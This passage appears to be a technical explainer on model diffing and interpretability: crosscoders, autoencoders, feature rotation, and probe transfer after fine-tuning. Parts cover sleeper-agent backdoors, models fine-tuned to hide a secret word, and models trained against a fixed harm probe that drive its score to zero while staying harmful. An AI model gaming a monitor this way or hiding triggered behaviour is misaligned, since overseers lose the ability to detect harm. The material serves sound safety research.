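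A "toxic persona" feature controlled misalignment most effectively. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed misalignment. The feature was active in every misaligned model examined. The same direction worked in both versions of the model, so fine-tuning can't have turned it very far. But the ranking includes only old features that became more active. If training had created a new feature, or turned an old one toward a direction the dictionary doesn't cover, this method would probably have missed it.

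Natural language autoencoders, a newer tool, offer a more direct test of reuse. One network turns an activation into a short description, and another rebuilds the activation from the description. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied autoencoders trained on four original models to fine-tuned versions of those models. For each original model, 20 of these versions had learned to hide a secret word in a game of Taboo.

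They also measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations. They scaled the old and new activations to equal length, then divided the squared distance between them by the variance of the original model's activations on neutral prompts. A value of 1 means an activation moved about as far as a typical neutral prompt's activation is from the average.

| Model | Movement, neutral prompts | Movement, Taboo prompts | Change in explained variance, neutral | Change in explained variance, Taboo |
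|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.088 | 0.300 | +0.091 | +0.101 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.097 | 0.263 | +0.045 | −0.019 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.101 | 0.516 | +0.048 | −0.045 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.177 | 0.720 | −0.075 | −0.309 |

(The last two columns give the autoencoder's score on the fine-tuned models minus its score on the original model.)

The old autoencoders worked on most of the light fine-tunes but did clearly worse on the Llama ones. The Qwen autoencoder became unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens. How far activations moved did not reliably indicate how well an autoencoder would still work. Activations moved quite far in Gemma-3-27B with little loss, and the Qwen scores rose.

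Activations moved three to five times as far on Taboo prompts as on neutral ones. Adding a constant vector would have moved them about equally far on both, so these fine-tunes did more than that.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues then used the autoencoders to describe the differences between models. Subtracting one model's activations from another's removes the large mean that all activations share, so a difference is unlike anything the autoencoder saw in training. On three Qwen models trained on bad advice, the descriptions averaged 2.67 out of 5, compared with 3.55 for the Activation Difference Lens and 1.80 for an agent that could only question the models. After further training on differences, the share of descriptions in Qwen that named the secret word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Taboo models left out of that training.

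### Tracking features as they turn

Researchers can test whether features keep their directions by continuing to train the old autoencoder on the new model's activations. Each feature keeps its index, so the cosine between its old and new directions measures how far it has turned.

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, applied this to "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. New data can rotate an autoencoder's features even if the model hasn't changed, so they trained the autoencoder in two ways, one introducing the sleeper agent's data before its model and the other introducing the model first. They then looked for features that rotated a lot in the second step both ways. In one experiment, 169 of about 256,000 features had a cosine below 0.7 between their directions before and after that step in both cases. A judge model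 linked 12% of these to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features.

They warn that the whole representation could rotate during fine-tuning without making any important difference. Their two paths only partly protect against this. A rotation of the whole space would turn every feature in the step that changes the model, but none in the step that changes only the data. The method would then select whatever features the data had turned. A possible remedy is to fit one rotation to all the old and new feature directions, then look for features that turned differently from the rest.

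*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar et al., 2026) used the same cosine to test whether features stay aligned when a language model learns to process images. Feature directions stayed closest to the originals when the autoencoder was trained only on text tokens. When image tokens were included, the directions turned further in the early layers, because image tokens enter the model in a different part of the space from text tokens.

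They counted a feature as adapted if it responded to images and its cosine was among the lowest quarter. This gave about 5%, 20% and 13% of features in three models. These percentages don't measure how much of the space rotated, because some features will always be in the lowest quarter, even if none has turned far. Still, removing the most important spatial features from those selected lowered accuracy on questions about spatial relations by 6% to 31%, while accuracy on general questions about images changed by at most 1.5%.

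### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder avoids the assumption of fixed directions altogether. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it as an autoencoder that reads from several layers or models at once. For an old activation h₁ and a new one h₂, it calculates a single list of feature activities,

f = ReLU(E₁h₁ + E₂h₂ + e),

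and rebuilds each activation with its own directions:

ĥ₁ = D₁f + b₁

ĥ₂ = D₂f + b₂

Each feature has one column in D₁ and another in D₂. It is the same feature in both models because it is active on the same text, even if the two columns point in different directions.

The drawback of this flexibility is that the crosscoder can represent a change to every activation without any feature unique to either model. Suppose training applied the same affine map, h₂ = Mh₁ + c, to every activation. The crosscoder can represent this exactly by setting D₂ = MD₁ and b₂ = Mb₁ + c. If the change is a shift (M = I), the directions also stay the same, and only the constants b₁ and b₂ differ.

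Researchers usually look for differences in the lengths of a feature's two directions. The relative decoder norm,

‖d₁‖ / (‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖),

is near 1 for a feature of the old model, near 0 for one of the new model and near 0.5 for a shared one. A rotation leaves it at 0.5, and so does a shift. A researcher who checks only this number could miss a persona change of either kind. In the medical-advice experiment, a crosscoder found no feature that belonged to the bad model alone, which is what we would expect if training had mostly shifted the activations (though a poorly trained crosscoder could give the same result).

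The number is also noisy. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that features exclusive to one model tend to be hard to interpret because they activate too often and on too many unrelated things. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) notes that many features flagged as specific to one model represent concepts both models share. Its method instead models the change in each MLP's computation, so that every feature it learns corresponds to something fine-tuning changed.

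Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address another weakness. Narrow fine-tuning changes activations so little that an ordinary crosscoder can ignore the change and still rebuild both activations well. They added a penalty on errors in the difference itself:

‖(h₂ − h₁) − (D₂ − D₁)f‖²

In this method, only features outside a reserved shared group may contribute. The formula has no constant term, so a shift has to appear as a feature that is active almost everywhere. Across 10 fine-tuned models, the method found features that controlled the trained behavior and did about as well as the Activation Difference Lens.

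Crosscoders are most useful when two models share no coordinates. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) trained a crosscoder on a Llama model and a Qwen model. To transfer a persona vector from one model to the other, it found the shared features closest to the vector in the first model and used those features' directions in the second.

### A fixed probe and a moving one

Probes rely on the same assumptions as the other tools, and training models against probes produced both a translation and a rotation in one experiment. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) started with two models that readily answered harmful requests. A probe gave each token of an answer a score, z = w·h + b, with positive scores indicating harm. LoRA training then penalized every token that scored above −1, while a second penalty kept the model close to its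 original behavior on harmless requests.

With a fixed probe, the penalty fell to zero but the models stayed harmful. The activations for harmful and harmless answers both moved in the direction −w until the harmful ones crossed the probe's boundary, but the two classes remained separable.

When the researchers kept updating the probe during training, the models became much less harmful, and the probe's direction turned by up to about 90 degrees. Yet a new linear probe still detected harmful text almost as well as in the original models, with ranking scores of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89.

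Training can make a fixed probe fail even when the classes remain separable, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose harmful answers sit at (2, 0) and harmless ones at (−2, 0), and the probe labels an answer harmful if its first coordinate is above 0. If training shifts everything by (−3, 0), the classes move to (−1, 0) and (−5, 0), and the probe labels both harmless. The distance between them hasn't changed, so a new threshold of −3 would separate them again.

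An updated probe finds that threshold, so the shift no longer helps. To keep the penalty low, the model has to reduce the difference the probe uses. Suppose the harmful examples end up at (−5, 2) and the harmless ones at (−5, 0). The old direction no longer separates them, but the second coordinate does so perfectly. The best probe direction has turned by 90 degrees, and the concept is as readable as before.

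Probes can still detect the concept after behavior improves, because the researchers fitted them to a fixed set of labeled answers, while the penalty applied to answers the model wrote itself. A model can stop writing harmful answers and still recognize them. When asked for instructions to make a bomb, one trained model wrote a recipe for a "bomb dish", and a new probe still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb".

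The scores make the improvement in behavior look cleaner than it was. The models almost never refused outright, and many answers, especially from Mistral 7B, were disrupted text. Some of the 90-degree turn may be noise from fitting, as with the truth probes.

### Should the models be aligned first?

If a rotation of coordinates can create a false difference, it seems natural to remove it with a Procrustes fit before subtracting. The aligned difference is h₂ − Rh₁, where R is the fitted rotation. Whether this helps depends on what training did:

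| What training did | Plain subtraction gives | Subtraction after alignment gives |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated the activations and all later weights to match | A false difference | Zero, correctly |
| Added v to every activation | v | v if the fit used centered activations, otherwise much less |
| Rotated the activations but not the later weights | A real difference | Zero, wrongly |

The middle row describes a practical danger. In the earlier example with activations at (10, 1) and (10, −1), a rotation about the origin reproduced 98% of the squared movement caused by a shift. Alignment without centering would therefore erase almost the whole persona vector. Calculating R from centered activations but applying it to the original ones avoids this, because the shift remains in the difference. R also has to be the solution closest to the identity. Otherwise, it could arbitrarily rotate directions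 that the prompts don't cover, and the large common mean would rotate with them.

Centering doesn't help with the last row, where alignment hides a real change. Fitting R on neutral text and applying it to persona prompts helps only if the persona change is absent from neutral text, but the Activation Difference Lens shows that narrow fine-tuning also changes activations on unrelated text.

A better test is to insert the old model's activations at one layer of the new model and run the remaining layers. If the unrotated activations produce sensible answers, the later layers still use the old coordinates, and any rotation in the data is a real change that alignment would hide. If only the rotated activations work, the coordinates have changed. The evidence favors subtracting without alignment after light fine-tuning. Alignment is necessary for separately trained models and worth testing after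 very long further training.

### Checking an old probe or steering vector

Someone who has a probe or steering vector from an old model can find out whether it still works without first settling the geometry. It makes sense to start with the cheapest checks:

1. Give both models exactly the same tokens, including the chat template. Repeat the comparison in plain text if one model has never seen the template.
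2. Run the old probe on labeled texts in the new model. Measure how well it ranks the examples as well as how many it classifies correctly.
3. If the ranking is good but the classifications are wrong, set a new threshold. This is the pattern a shift produces.
4. If the ranking is worse, fit a new probe. If the new probe also does badly, the concept has become harder to read and no rotation will restore it.
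5. If the new probe works, fit a rotation on neutral text and test it on several old probes at once. If it repairs them all, one change of direction explains the failures. If it repairs only some, refit the others one by one.
6. Test a steering vector separately, because a vector can still steer well when the matching probe has failed. Compare it with a new vector and with a random one of the same length, and judge written answers instead of multiple-choice scores.
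7. Repeat the checks after any further training. If the training used the probe's own scores, don't rely on that probe to judge the result: test the model's behavior and fit a new probe.
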